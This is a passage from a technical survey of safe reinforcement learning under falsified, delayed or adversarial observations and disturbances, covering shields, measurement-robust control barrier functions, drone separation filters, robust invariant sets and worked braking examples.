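| No | No | No | 99.5% |
| No | No | Yes | 0.5% |
| Yes | No | No | 8.5% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 44% |

When both cars were tested without the filter, the car trained with it hit obstacles five times as often as the car trained without it. In a second experiment, the collision rates were 60% after training with the filter and 34% after training without it.

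*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests phasing out the shield by applying it with a probability that falls over time, so the agent gradually experiences the penalties for unsafe actions. This makes sense when the shield is overcautious and a violation would do little harm. When a violation could kill someone, the shield should stay on. The table gives a strong reason to keep it, since the filter cut the hit rate from 99.5% to 0.5% even for a car that had never met an obstacle in training.

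### The shield must see the true state

All these guarantees assume that the shield receives the true state. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues solve, the environment can choose any reading the model permits, but the reading is always accurate. The adversary in robust shielding chooses transition probabilities and can't change what the shield observes. The safety layer adds its predicted change to the measured value, so if a thermometer reads one degree too low, the room can become one degree too warm.

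A shield with correct logic can still allow a dangerous action if its sensor readings are wrong. If the water tank contains 95 litres but the gauge reads 90, the shield allows the controller to open the valve. The wear rule then keeps the valve open for three seconds, and the level can reach 101 litres in a tank with a capacity of 100.

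## Safety filters that receive false or late observations

Suppose a filter lets a car maintain its speed only when the gap ahead is above 15 m, and the controller behind the filter always tries to maintain speed. If the true gap is 13 m but the sensor reads 16 m, the filter allows the action. Raising the limit to 18 m blocks it. As long as the sensor error stays within 3 m, any reading above 18 m means the true gap is above 15 m. As with CARRL, the drawback is needless braking, here at gaps between 15 and 18 m even when the sensor is accurate.

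The higher limit is a shortcut for a more general test, in which a robust filter allows an action only if it is safe in every state consistent with the reading. For example, a reading of 16 m is consistent with any gap from 13 to 19 m, and keeping speed is unsafe at some of these gaps, so the filter rejects that action. The test takes one subtraction for a single distance but much more computation for a camera image or many drones, and sometimes no action passes.

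### A margin for sensor error

A control barrier function h is non-negative in safe states. For the car, h could be the gap minus 15 m, and the filter could limit the speed at which the gap closes to 0.5 · h metres per second. At a true gap of 16 m, the limit should be 0.5 m/s, but if the sensor reads 19 m, the filter allows 2 m/s.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the rule by the most that an error of size ε could change it. Their version requires

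rate of change of h ≥ −α(h) + ε · (L₁ + L₂ · size of the action),

where the filter computes h and its rate of change from the estimated state, and α(h) is the permitted rate of decrease. L₁ limits how quickly the rest of the rule varies from one state to another, and L₂ limits how quickly the effect of an action does. For the car, L₁ is 0.5 and L₂ is 0, so the margin is 3 · 0.5 = 1.5 m/s. At a reading of 19 m, the car may close at 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 m/s, which is exactly right for a true gap of 16 m. L₂ matters when the same action works differently in different states. Strong actions then need a larger margin than gentle ones.

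The system provably stays safe if, for every reading it might get in a safe state, some action satisfies the tightened rule and the controller takes it. But a barrier that works with perfect sensors can fail this condition with poor ones. An error is tolerable only if it is small compared with either the controller's influence on h or the margin left when the controller does nothing. Dean and colleagues use this to work out where a learned sensor needs the most training data.

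They tested the filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle within limits. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured angle, the Segway left the safe region under an ordinary barrier but not under the robust one. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the angle. In that run the error reached 0.201, slightly more than the filter allowed for, without causing a violation. The tests compare single runs and involve no attacker, so they demonstrate the filter more than they measure its reliability. The controller was hand-designed, but a DQN could use the same rule as an action mask.

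### From an attacked image to a set of states

The margin requires a known limit on the error in the estimated state. An attacker who alters a camera image has a limit on the pixels instead, and a tiny change in pixels can cause a large error in the estimate. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, convert one limit into the other while the system runs:

1. A verification tool computes the range of positions and headings that the perception network could output for any image within ε of the one received. It uses linear bounds of the same general kind as Fast-Lin.
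2. The filter widens this range by the network's known error on clean images. The result is a box that contains the true state.
3. For the proposed action, the filter finds the lowest safety value over every state in the box and every permitted disturbance to the motion. The safety value of a state is the smallest future distance to the edge of the safe region if the controller acts as safely as possible from then on.
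4. If the lowest value is negative, the filter substitutes the action whose lowest value is highest.

The example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway using a camera and a simple hand-designed steering rule. An attack with an ε of 0.021 drove the aircraft off the runway without the filter but not with it. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, but the image had only 8 by 16 pixels and the state only three variables. The safety values come from a grid whose size grows exponentially with the number of variables, so this method has the same scaling problem as shields. The proof also assumes that there is a single control input and that the same steering direction helps in every state in the box.

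That last condition often fails around obstacles. Suppose a pillar stands straight ahead, but its true position could be slightly to the left or to the right. Swerving to either side is safe for only one of those positions, so a filter that requires an action to be safe in every possible state can approve only stopping. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) describes this as the typical failure of filters that check whole sets of states. Filters that instead check one estimated state and add a margin tend to allow collisions as the estimation error grows.

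Their compromise assumes the worst case only for how the system moves by itself, and calculates the effect of steering at the estimated position. The filter can therefore pick one side of the pillar. It can then check with little computation whether that choice is safe for every possible state, but it can't guarantee this in advance. In a second version, a neural network learns the margin. This version is less cautious and needs less computation, but has no formal guarantee.

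In simulations that included a quadrotor with 12 state variables, both versions prevented collisions, while the other robust filters either allowed collisions or were too cautious. Rober and colleagues also ran the learned version on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which crossed a field of obstacles despite drift in its position estimate. With an ordinary barrier, the robot hit an obstacle under the same kind of drift. Tests on real machines are rare in this literature, though drift is a much milder disturbance than an attack.

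### Using earlier readings to narrow the set

All of these filters ignore earlier readings, which makes them brake more than necessary. Suppose the car's previous reading was 22 m, which put the gap between 19 and 25 m, and the gap can change by at most 2 m per step. The gap must now be between 17 and 27 m. The new reading of 16 m puts it between 13 and 19 m. Together, the two ranges put the gap between 17 and 19 m, so the car can safely keep its speed, although the latest reading alone would not permit it.

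*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* builds shields on this principle. After every action, the shield lists all the states the system could have reached from those on the previous list, and removes any that could not have produced the new observation. It allows an action only if there is a safe way to continue from every list that could result. The shield needs a model of which transitions and observations are possible, but not of how likely they are.

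The main experiments used REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, on six grid tasks where the agent couldn't observe its full situation. The agent broke the safety rule in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes without a shield, and in none with one. Giving an unshielded agent the list of possible states as an extra input sped up learning in some tasks but did not make the agent safe.

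A DQN in one of these tasks shows why the extra information was not enough. The agent was in a maze with traps and did not know which of several squares it occupied. Moving south was good from some of them but led towards a trap from others. The network scored south highest, at about 784, against 733 for the next best move, and the agent crashed two moves later, for a penalty of 1,000. When the list of possible squares contained only the dangerous ones, the network scored south at −456. A Q-value is an expected value, so a large gain from the likely squares can outweigh a crash from the others. The shield rejects a move if it is unsafe from even one possible square. DQNs with the shield still had trouble learning the best policy in these tasks, perhaps because they had too little data to learn how to use the lists.

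These tests cover missing information but not deliberately falsified readings. The rule for avoiding unsafe states would also hold against an attacker if the model listed, for each state, every reading within ε of the true one as possible. These longer lists would make the shield allow fewer actions.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) instead builds its set of states from data with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a network's output into a set containing the true state with a chosen probability. The shield allows an action only if it is permitted in every state in the set. The case study is again a taxiing aircraft. Conformal prediction relies on calibration images that resemble those seen in use, so the chosen probability no longer applies once an attacker alters the images seen in use.

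### Late readings

A late reading can cause the same failure as a false one. If the gap closes at 3 m/s and the reading is one second old, the filter receives 16 m when the true gap is 13 m, although the sensor measured correctly.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields that tolerate delays up to a fixed number of steps. Such a shield has only an old state and a record of the actions taken since, so it must allow for everything the surroundings might have done in the meantime and might do next. The algorithm first solves the shield game with no delay. It then discards the states from which the controller could not guarantee safety with a delay of one step, uses the remaining states to solve the game for two steps, and so on. In the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the delay, but discarding states early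 keeps it manageable. For a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, the calculation took 0.8 seconds with no delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

The shields were tested in the driving simulator CARLA on its standard driving program, altered to drive recklessly. In one scenario, a second car approached the same junction, and in the other, pedestrians could move a metre in any direction at each step. The shielded car had no collisions in any test. With longer delays the shield braked earlier, and it often switched on and off because the worst behaviour it had prepared for did not occur. Rounding in the model sometimes left the shield with no allowed action at the crossing, but the car never broke the safety rule.

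The effect of delay was clearer in a grid world, where a robot collected treasure while a child chased it at random and the shield prevented collisions. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score over 2,000 steps fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the number of shield interventions rose from 91 to 122. None of these controllers was a trained network. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends the method to shields that act before the controller chooses, as a DQN's action mask requires.

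### Two filters for drones with false positions

The designs above all restrict the controller's actions, but a filter could instead correct the controller's input. Zongo and Wei compared the two approaches on small delivery drones in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. The drones broadcast their satellite-derived positions to one another, so a fault in satellite navigation, or an attack on it, can falsify both a drone's own position and those of its neighbours.

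The tests used the air traffic simulator BlueSky, with about 65 drones per episode on routes that crossed and merged. Each drone followed a fixed route at a cruising speed of 20 m/s. Once a second, it could hold its speed or change it by about 2.6 m/s in either direction. A PPO policy trained only on accurate positions made these choices. Two drones that came within 100 m of each other counted as a near mid-air collision. At full strength, the attack could shift each position coordinate by up to 60 m and each speed by up to 2 m/s. It always made the traffic look safer than it was.

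Both filters first estimate the most dangerous traffic consistent with the reports. In the main comparison, they allowed for errors of up to 42 m. The calculation moves each pair of drones 42 m towards each other along each coordinate and adjusts their speeds so that they approach each other as fast as possible. The filters then use this estimate differently.

The action filter applies a control barrier function to it:

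h = distance² − 100² + α · distance · (rate at which the distance grows),

where α is a number of seconds chosen by hand. An action is allowed if h after the next step would be at least 80% of its current value. Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, 300 m apart and closing at 20 m/s, and α is 5. Then h is 80,000 − 30,000 = 50,000, so it must stay above 40,000. Holding speed gives 40,400 and passes. Speeding up gives about 35,700, so the filter blocks it. If the policy proposes a blocked action, the filter substitutes the nearest allowed one.

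The observation filter gives the policy the dangerous observation instead of the reported one, and the drone takes whatever action the policy chooses.

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes for each setting. The action filter made no measurable difference to near-collisions or to the distances between drones, whatever error it allowed for. The observation filter reduced near-collisions at every attack strength in the table below, which gives the average number per episode.

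| Largest position error | No filter | Corrected input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 15 m | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 21 m | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 30 m | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 45 m | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 60 m | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Average of all strengths tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The average minimum separation also rose, from 250 m to 375 m. When positions were accurate, however, the filter raised near-collisions from 2 to 8 in 100 episodes. This difference could be chance, but a more pessimistic version of the filter also did worse than no filter under the same conditions. False alarms can cause conflicts, because a drone that slows down to avoid a neighbour that isn't there may get in another drone's way.

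The result depends on how much error the filter assumes. A filter that allowed for only 6 m gave little protection once the true errors reached 15 m, and one that allowed for the full 60 m raised too many false alarms at low attack strengths. The 42 m setting worked well across the range, but Zongo and Wei found it by trying several values against known attacks. An operator would have to choose a setting based on knowledge of the local streets and the likely attackers. The two suggest 42 to 60 m among tall buildings and 24 to 30 m in suburbs.

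### Why correcting the input worked better

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to the methods' time horizons. The barrier checks whether one number will be acceptable a second from now. The policy learned from millions of interactions to resolve conflicts over many steps, and a filter that overrides single actions can interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked. Correcting the input keeps these learned responses and applies them to more cautious observations.

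Disruption explains some of the results better than others. When the action filter allowed for errors of 42 m or less, it seldom changed an action, so it can't have disrupted much. It more likely failed because the policy was still acting on false positions almost all the time, and the filter intervened too rarely to make up for that. Disruption is a better explanation for the 60 m setting, where the filter overrode every decision at low attack strengths and still didn't help.

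The barrier was also weak. Zongo and Wei designed it by hand and added it to a policy trained without it, and the three speed commands allow only coarse corrections. The barrier's performance depended heavily on α. In the head-on example, raising α from 5 to 20 changes h from 50,000 to −40,000, so the same encounter goes from safe to unsafe. The action filter did best with α at 1, lost its benefit at 10, and did worse than no filter at 20. The observation filter gave similar results at all four values tested, because moving the drones closer together matters much more than adjusting their speeds. Zongo and Wei accept that a barrier trained together with the policy might do better. The experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a crude barrier to a finished policy, but not against filtering actions in general.

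Both filters treat the reported heading as correct because it comes from a compass and motion sensors instead of satellites. An attacker who could falsify the heading might make a head-on encounter look like a harmless crossing, and neither filter would correct for this. The study also didn't measure how much the extra caution lengthened flights.

Despite its poor average results, action filtering can come with a proof that the filtered actions keep the system in the safe region, whatever the policy proposes. An observation filter has no such proof because its safety depends on how the policy responds to danger. A regulator who requires provable safety might therefore prefer the action filter. But the proof holds only if the estimated traffic is the true worst case, which the published formula doesn't always find. For two drones 200 m apart from east to west and 5 m apart from north to south,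 the formula moves them past each other in the north-south direction and puts them 140 m apart, while the most dangerous arrangement within the same limits puts them 116 m apart.

### What may carry over to a DQN

The drone policy chose among three actions, as a DQN would, and the observation filter needs no access to the network. The filter should therefore be just as easy to put in front of a DQN. For the car, it would subtract 3 m from every reading.

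Correcting the observation would help only if the DQN responds well to danger that it observes correctly. SafeDQN's collision penalties, for example, are too small to teach real caution, and an observation that shows more danger would not change that. The corrected observation may also be unlike anything in training, with every neighbour close at once, and a DQN's scores are least reliable in such states. Zongo and Wei raise this concern too, but saw no sign of the problem with PPO.

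CARRL finds a separate worst case for each action, whereas the observation filter uses one corrected observation for all of them. This is enough when the worst case is always a smaller gap. But if a pillar might be slightly to the left or to the right, the corrected observation would place it on one side, and the DQN might steer to the other, where the pillar really is.

A DQN could combine the two filters. It would score all its actions on the corrected input, drop those that fail the barrier, and take the highest-scoring action left. This should interfere less with its policy than taking the nearest allowed action, since it would choose the substitute by its scores. Zongo and Wei tested each filter only by itself.

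### Training the drones against false positions

The same research group also tried to make the policy itself robust. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation*, Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues first train a PPO policy on accurate positions and freeze a copy of it. They then train a second policy on observations that are false with probability R. They generate each false observation with a single step of the fast gradient sign method, aiming to lower the frozen network's estimate of future reward, so training needs no lengthy search for attacks.

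The second policy needs two penalties. One smooths it against false observations, and the other keeps it close to the frozen policy when observations are accurate. Without the second penalty, training became unstable and near-collisions were frequent even with accurate positions.

The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until about 25% of observations were false, and the robust policy had almost none until about 35%. When 95% were false, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per episode and the robust policy about 5. The two policies did about equally well with accurate positions, so this protection did not reduce safety in normal operation, unlike the observation filter, which may have.

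The counts cannot be compared with those for the filters, because the attacks differ. In the filter study, R sets the size of an error that is always present, while in the training study it is the chance of a full-sized error at each step. The training attack also searches for the observation that the network rates worst, which usually makes traffic look more dangerous than it is, whereas the attack on the filters hides danger. The results therefore give little evidence of how the robust policy would cope with hidden danger. Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues acknowledge that their errors are independent from one step to the next. A real attacker may copy the true satellite signal and then slowly drag the position away, and they expect their policy's advantage to shrink against such an attack. They compared their policy only with the ordinary one, not with another robust policy.

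Zongo and Wei expect training and input correction to complement each other, which seems plausible. However, they have not tested the filter on the robust policy. A policy trained to ignore false alarming observations might also respond less to the alarming observations that the filter supplies.

### A learned detector and a backup policy

When no model of the system is available, a filter can learn from failures. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) search near a safe run for states from which the controller goes on to fail. They train a detector to recognise these states and a backup policy to recover from them. While the system runs, control switches to the backup policy whenever the detector classifies the state as dangerous.

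The attack disturbs the system's dynamics, as a bump in the ground or a gust of wind would, rather than falsifying its observations. The tests covered 20 combinations of task and learning algorithm, including simulated walking robots and an F-16, but none used a DQN. The defence stopped between 82.6% and 100% of attacks on the original controller, and average performance changed by only 5.78%.

In a harder test, Xiong and colleagues ran the attack search again on the defended controller. It found at least 22.93% fewer unsafe states than before, and none in three simple control tasks. The smallest reduction was for the humanoid robot, controlled by PPO, even though its defence had stopped 91.9% of the attacks on the original controller. Protection against known attacks was therefore a poor predictor of protection against new ones. Xiong and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, because some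 states are beyond recovery and the detector learned only from attacks that the search had found. The detector also takes the observed state as its input, so an attacker who falsifies that state could prevent the backup policy from ever taking over.

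## Worst-case disturbances to the dynamics and the actuators

Stronger disturbances increase the number of states from which no backup policy can keep the system safe. Suppose a car is closing in on the vehicle ahead at 8 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². It needs 8² / (2 · 6) = 5.3 m to stop closing. If a downhill slope or a worn brake reduces its deceleration by 2 m/s², it needs 8² / (2 · 4) = 8 m. A 6 m gap is therefore enough without the disturbance, but with it the car hits the vehicle ahead at a relative speed of 4 m/s even under full braking.

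### Safety as a game

Control engineers treat this problem as a game like the one behind a shield, with an adversary that picks a disturbance within a fixed limit at each step. Let h(s) be a safety margin that is non-negative in safe states. For the car, it can be the gap. The safety value V(s) is the lowest margin that will ever occur from state s onwards if both sides play as well as possible:

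V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions a of min over disturbances w of V(s′) },

where s′ is the state that follows from s, a and w. In words, the lowest margin is either the present one or the lowest one still to come. The minimum is inside the maximum, so the adversary responds to the controller's action and the controller can't rely on luck.

At a gap of 6 m, the car's safety value is 6 − 5.3 = 0.7 m without the disturbance and 6 − 8 = −2 m with it. The negative value means the car has 2 m less room than it needs.

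The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the largest robust invariant set. From each of them, some action keeps the system in the set whatever the disturbance does. From any other state, the adversary can force a violation, even if that state satisfies the constraints. While the car is closing in, the set contains every state where the gap is at least speed² / 8. Without the disturbance, a gap of speed² / 12 would be enough.

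For a controller that compares actions, the Q-function form is more useful:

Q_h(s, a, w) = min{ h(s), max over a′ of min over w′ of Q_h(s′, a′, w′) }.

An action is safe if Q_h(s, a, w) is at least zero for every permitted disturbance w. Robust shielding solves a similar game over sets of transition probabilities, but its guarantee allows a small chance of failure, which the condition on Q_h does not.

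### Learning the robust invariant set

Computing V on a grid, as GUARDIAN does, is practical only for systems with few state variables. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023) instead learn V in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*. Unlike an average cost, the safety value depends on the worst moment, so safe moments can't make up for a dangerous one.

Li and colleagues begin with policy iteration, which alternates between two steps:

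1. For the current policy, find the lowest margin that the worst disturbances could cause from each state.
2. In each state, switch to the action whose worst possible next state has the highest value.

The set of states that the policy can keep safe never shrinks from one round to the next. Li and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states and actions, this set converges to the largest robust invariant set.

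The recursion needs one change before a program can solve it by repeated updates. As written, it has false solutions. For example, V = −100 in every state satisfies it whenever no margin is below −100. Li and colleagues therefore use a discounted version,

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · min{ h(s), max over a of min over w of V(s′) },

which has exactly one solution. That solution approaches the true safety value as γ approaches 1.

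For continuous states and actions, three neural networks replace the table. One estimates Q_h, one is a safety policy that picks actions to raise it, and one is an adversary that picks disturbances to lower it. The safety policy alone is useless for most tasks because it stays as far from danger as it can, so the car would never follow another vehicle. Li and colleagues therefore add a task policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping Q_h at or above zero under the adversary's disturbance. They train it with SAC and a Lagrange multiplier, and call the result SAC-RIS.

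### Tests on a moving mass, a cart-pole and a quadrotor

Li and colleagues first checked the learned set on a problem with a known answer. A mass moves along a line, and both its position and its speed must stay between −2 and 2. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1 and the disturbance by up to 0.5. The mass can safely pass the midpoint at speeds up to 2 without the disturbance, but only up to about 1.4 with it. The stopping-distance formula gives an invariant set that covers about 83% of the permitted positions and speeds without the disturbance and 67% with it. The learned boundaries matched the true ones well in both cases.

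The main tests used two simulated tasks. In one, a cart had to reach a target quickly while its pole stayed within 0.2 radians of upright. In the other, a quadrotor had to follow a circle in a vertical plane while staying between 0.5 and 1.5 m above the ground. The disturbances were extra forces on the cart and extra thrust on the quadrotor, up to half as strong as the controls.

SAC-RIS finished training with no violations in either task, while SAC-Lagrangian and a method called RAC violated the constraints substantially. Li and colleagues report the violations as training curves over five runs, without exact figures. The comparison with RAC is more informative, because RAC also learns a safety value and uses it to restrict its policy, but assumes no disturbances. Without disturbances, SAC-RIS again had no violations and earned about as much reward as the other two.

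The disturbances in this test came from the adversary that SAC-RIS had trained with. The baselines had not encountered it in training, and an adversary trained against them might have done more damage. More importantly, an adversary trained from scratch against the finished SAC-RIS policy might find a weakness that the original one missed. Xiong and colleagues found unsafe states when they repeated their attack search on controllers they had already defended.

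SAC-RIS also violated the constraints considerably during training. Li and colleagues conclude that training has to take place in a simulator.

### A second adversary that attacks the reward

A disturbance can also worsen a controller's performance without making it unsafe. A headwind, for example, may delay a delivery drone but never cause a collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) trains against both kinds of disturbance. Its dually robust actor-critic (DRAC) has one adversary that lowers the safety value and another that lowers the reward. At each training step, DRAC picks one of the two at random to disturb the system.

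Inside the robust invariant set, the task policy maximises its worst-case reward using only safe actions. Outside the set, where the adversary can force a violation, the policy ignores reward and minimises the violation. The car at a gap of 6 m can't avoid a collision, so it should brake fully, which limits the impact speed to 4 m/s.

DRAC gets this behaviour by learning a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state and training it towards a fixed maximum for states outside the set. SAC-RIS uses a single multiplier for all states.

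The tests covered the cart-pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. The car had to drive along the edge of a marked area without crossing its boundaries. The walker had to keep its torso nearly upright and at a safe height while forces pushed on its torso and feet. Two of the baselines, SAC and a robust version trained against an adversary that lowered its reward, received a bonus for staying safe instead of an explicit constraint. The table shows the results for all three tasks, again from five training runs each.

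| | No disturbance | Safety adversary | Reward adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with safety bonus | Violations | Violations | Violations |
| Robust SAC with safety bonus | Violations | Violations | Violations |
| SAC-Lagrangian | Safe | Violations | Violations |
| RAC | Safe | Violations | Violations |
| SAC-RIS | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| DRAC | Safe | Safe | Safe |

Robust SAC was trained against disturbances that lower the reward, but it was unsafe even when tested without any. SAC-Lagrangian and RAC were safe without disturbances but became unsafe under either attack.

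SAC-RIS stayed safe under the reward adversary even though it had not trained against one. The theory predicts this, because a robust invariant set covers every disturbance within the limit, whatever the adversary's aim. Training against the second adversary improved DRAC's performance rather than its safety. DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS, and even without disturbances it earned more than SAC-Lagrangian and RAC. But both adversaries in the test came from DRAC's training, so the earlier doubt about SAC-RIS applies here too.

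### Why a learned set comes without a proof

The convergence proofs for both methods assume finitely many states and exact calculations. The neural versions satisfy neither assumption, and several of their possible errors make the set too large, which is more dangerous than making it too small.

The learned adversary may miss the worst disturbance. If it found only disturbances that reduce the car's braking by 1 m/s², the safety network would learn that 6.4 m is enough room at 8 m/s, when the car needs 8 m. The mistake would not appear in any test that used the same adversary.

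Discounting also makes states look safer than they are. Suppose the margin will be 10 for the next 20 steps and then stay at −1 whatever the controller does. The true safety value is −1. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 10 · (1 − 0.99²⁰) − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 1, so the state counts as safe even though a violation is certain. Li and colleagues assume that γ is close enough to 1 for this not to matter, but how close it has to be depends on how far ahead the violation is.

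Finally, the network will have ordinary estimation errors, which matter when they change the sign of its output. An error of 0.5 m does no harm where the safety value is 20 m, but near the boundary it can make an unsafe state look safe. A controller that seeks reward will often operate near the boundary, because the fastest safe behaviour is usually there. Requiring Q_h to exceed a positive margin instead of zero would help, though nobody can tell from the network alone how large the margin should be.

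The match with the known set for the moving mass is encouraging, but that problem has only two state variables. The walker has 17, and there is no exact answer to compare its result with.

### Random and chosen actuator errors

In the cart-pole test, the disturbance pushes the cart along the same line as the motor, so it has the same effect as a motor error of up to half the maximum force in either direction. Most tests of actuator errors use random noise, which is much less demanding than the adversarial disturbance in the game.

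In the braking example, suppose the error in the car's braking is random, drawn afresh every 0.1 seconds from between −2 and 2 m/s². The errors mostly cancel out, so the stopping distance averages 5.3 m with a standard deviation of only about 0.3 m. Starting from a gap of 6 m, the car would collide in roughly 2% of stops, and a tester who ran 20 trials would probably see no collision. An adversary that always picks −2 m/s² causes a collision every time, although each error is still within the range of the random ones. A worn brake can have the same effect because it is also weak at every step.

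Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, measured this difference on simulated robots. They let the adversary add an error of up to ε to every part of the action. Their method trains an additional Q-network with a worst-case Bellman target,

r + γ · min over errors δ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ),

and updates the policy with a weighted mix of this network and an ordinary one. It finds the worst error with a gradient search, so it doesn't need to train a separate adversary. They applied it to PPO and to TD3, an actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions. The table gives average rewards for a four-legged "ant" under TD3, where actions run from −1 to 1 and ε was 0.15.

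| Error added to each action | TD3 | TD3 trained with noise | Worst-case TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,548 | 5,330 | 6,228 |
| Random, up to ε | 5,447 | 4,766 | 5,793 |
| Random direction, always ε | 4,656 | 4,360 | 5,201 |
| Chosen with ordinary Q-values | 3,435 | 3,283 | 4,928 |
| Chosen with worst-case Q-values | 719 | 2,130 | 2,853 |

Random errors reduced the standard agent's reward by 2%, while the strongest attack reduced it by 87%. The size of the errors explains little of the difference, since the agent still earned a reward of 4,656 under full-size errors in random directions. The strongest attack also did far more damage than the one based on ordinary Q-values. Ordinary Q-values are calculated as if the present error were the last. Worst-case Q-values include the effect of later errors, so an attacker can use them to find a small push now that leads to a fall later.

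Training with random noise was an unreliable defence. It helped the ant under the strongest attack, but a two-legged walker trained with PPO and noise scored 899 under that attack, compared with 1,319 for ordinary PPO. With an older approach, which trains the policy alongside a learned adversary, the ant earned a reward of only 705 even without an attack. In this table, worst-case training improved performance when there was no attack, but it took much more computing time. For the walker, the same number of TD3 training steps took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9.

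The study measured reward, not safety violations. A fall lowers the reward, so the two are related, but we can't tell from the figures how often the robots fell. Worst-case TD3 still lost more than half its reward under the strongest attack.

### When the backup controller has the same faulty motors

Two studies from 2026 count unsafe events under actuator noise. One of them, *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026), trains PPO together with a recovery controller, which takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a region the designers consider safe. The method reduced falls during training from about 3,900 to 15 for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

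In a separate test with a larger safe region, the runner was trained again with random noise on every action, including the recovery controller's. The average number of falls during training, over ten runs for each setting, was as follows:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Falls | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 164 | 4,609 |
| 0.05 | 182 | 4,212 |
| 0.10 | 388 | 2,813 |
| 0.20 | 1,659 | 1,863 |

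The number of falls varied so much between runs that the small rise at 0.05 could be chance. At 0.20, the noise was about as large as the recovery controller's actions, and the method failed. As in the braking example, the disturbance uses up the control force needed for a rescue. A backup controller that works through the same motors is therefore weakened just when it has to step in. Designers have to choose the safe region for the weakened motors, because a region that is right for healthy motors may be too large.

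In *EpiFlow*, Tayal, Tayal and Prakash (2026) train policies on a fixed set of recorded data, without further trials. For each state, their method estimates the highest reward achievable while staying safe, using a recursion much like the one for V but without the minimum over disturbances. They tested trained policies for a boat, HalfCheetah and the ant with random noise of 5%, 10% and 20% of the largest permitted action. Safety costs rose mildly, while rewards fell noticeably at the higher noise levels.

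That is a good result for a method that assumes no disturbances, but it is little evidence of how the method would handle a persistent or deliberate one. Tayal and colleagues also explain why their method can't just add the missing minimum. Each record contains only the next state that followed, so the data don't show what the worst disturbance would have done from the same state. For example, data from driving on dry roads don't show how far the car would have slid on ice.

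Harder tests need not take much extra work. The safe-control-gym suite, which supplied the quadrotor task, can add a constant offset or a sudden jolt to the controls instead of noise. It can also let a second agent set the outside forces, an option Yuan and colleagues included specifically for adversarial training. A single run with a constant offset would have revealed the car's problem at 6 m.

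### Playing the game with a DQN

SAC-RIS and DRAC need a policy network and an adversary network because they can't compare infinitely many actions and disturbances. A DQN has a short list of actions, and designers can make a short list of disturbances too. A safety network could then output one value for each pair of action and disturbance. The controller would mask every action whose lowest safety value over the listed disturbances is negative. If no action remained, it would take the action whose lowest value is highest, as DRAC's safety policy does.

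Suppose the car closes at 8 m/s with a gap of 12 m, and can either brake now or keep its speed for another half second. Without a disturbance, waiting leaves a gap of 8 m, which is more than the 5.3 m the car needs to stop. With a disturbance of 2 m/s², waiting leaves a gap of 7.75 m at a closing speed of 9 m/s, and the car then needs 10.1 m to stop. The lowest safety value for keeping speed is therefore about −2.4 m, so the controller removes that action. The lowest value for braking now is 12 − 8 = 4 m.

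The safety network would train on the discounted form of the recursion for Q_h, with an exact maximum and minimum over its outputs replacing the two learned policies. This removes the risk that a poorly trained adversary misses a listed disturbance, but estimation errors remain, and the maximum tends to select actions whose safety the network has overestimated. The replay buffer would also have to store the disturbance at each step, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible on a real road.

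The list of disturbances has to stay short. Three levels are enough for one braking error, but the walker's six disturbance forces at three levels each would give 3⁶ = 729 combinations for every action. With that many combinations, a learned adversary is again an attractive option.

A DQN suits the safety part of the game better than the reward part. Li and colleagues prove that a policy without randomness can achieve the best possible safety value, but the best worst-case reward may require randomness. Suppose a drone can take a northern or a southern route, each with a reward of 10, and an adversary can block one of them with wind. If the drone always flies north, the adversary blocks that route and the drone receives nothing. If the drone picks at random and the adversary has to commit beforehand, the drone receives 5 on average. A minimax Q-network, which Li and colleagues cite as earlier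 work on two-player games, addresses the reward part but has no safety constraint. Neither SAC-RIS nor DRAC was tested with a DQN in place of its policy networks.

The worst-case training of Nie and colleagues applies less directly to discrete actions, which they leave to future work. Their adversary adds a small number to each action, but a discrete set may have no action between "brake" and "keep speed". Designers could instead let the adversary replace the command, but they would have to limit how often it does so, because a policy has no effect if every command is replaced. For a weak brake, it is simpler to leave the command unchanged and treat the lost force as a disturbance to the motion, as the game does.

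The safety network would still need accurate observations. If the distance sensor might also be wrong by up to 3 m, the car closing at 8 m/s should brake at a reading of 11 m, which allows 8 m for stopping with the weakened brake and 3 m for sensor error.
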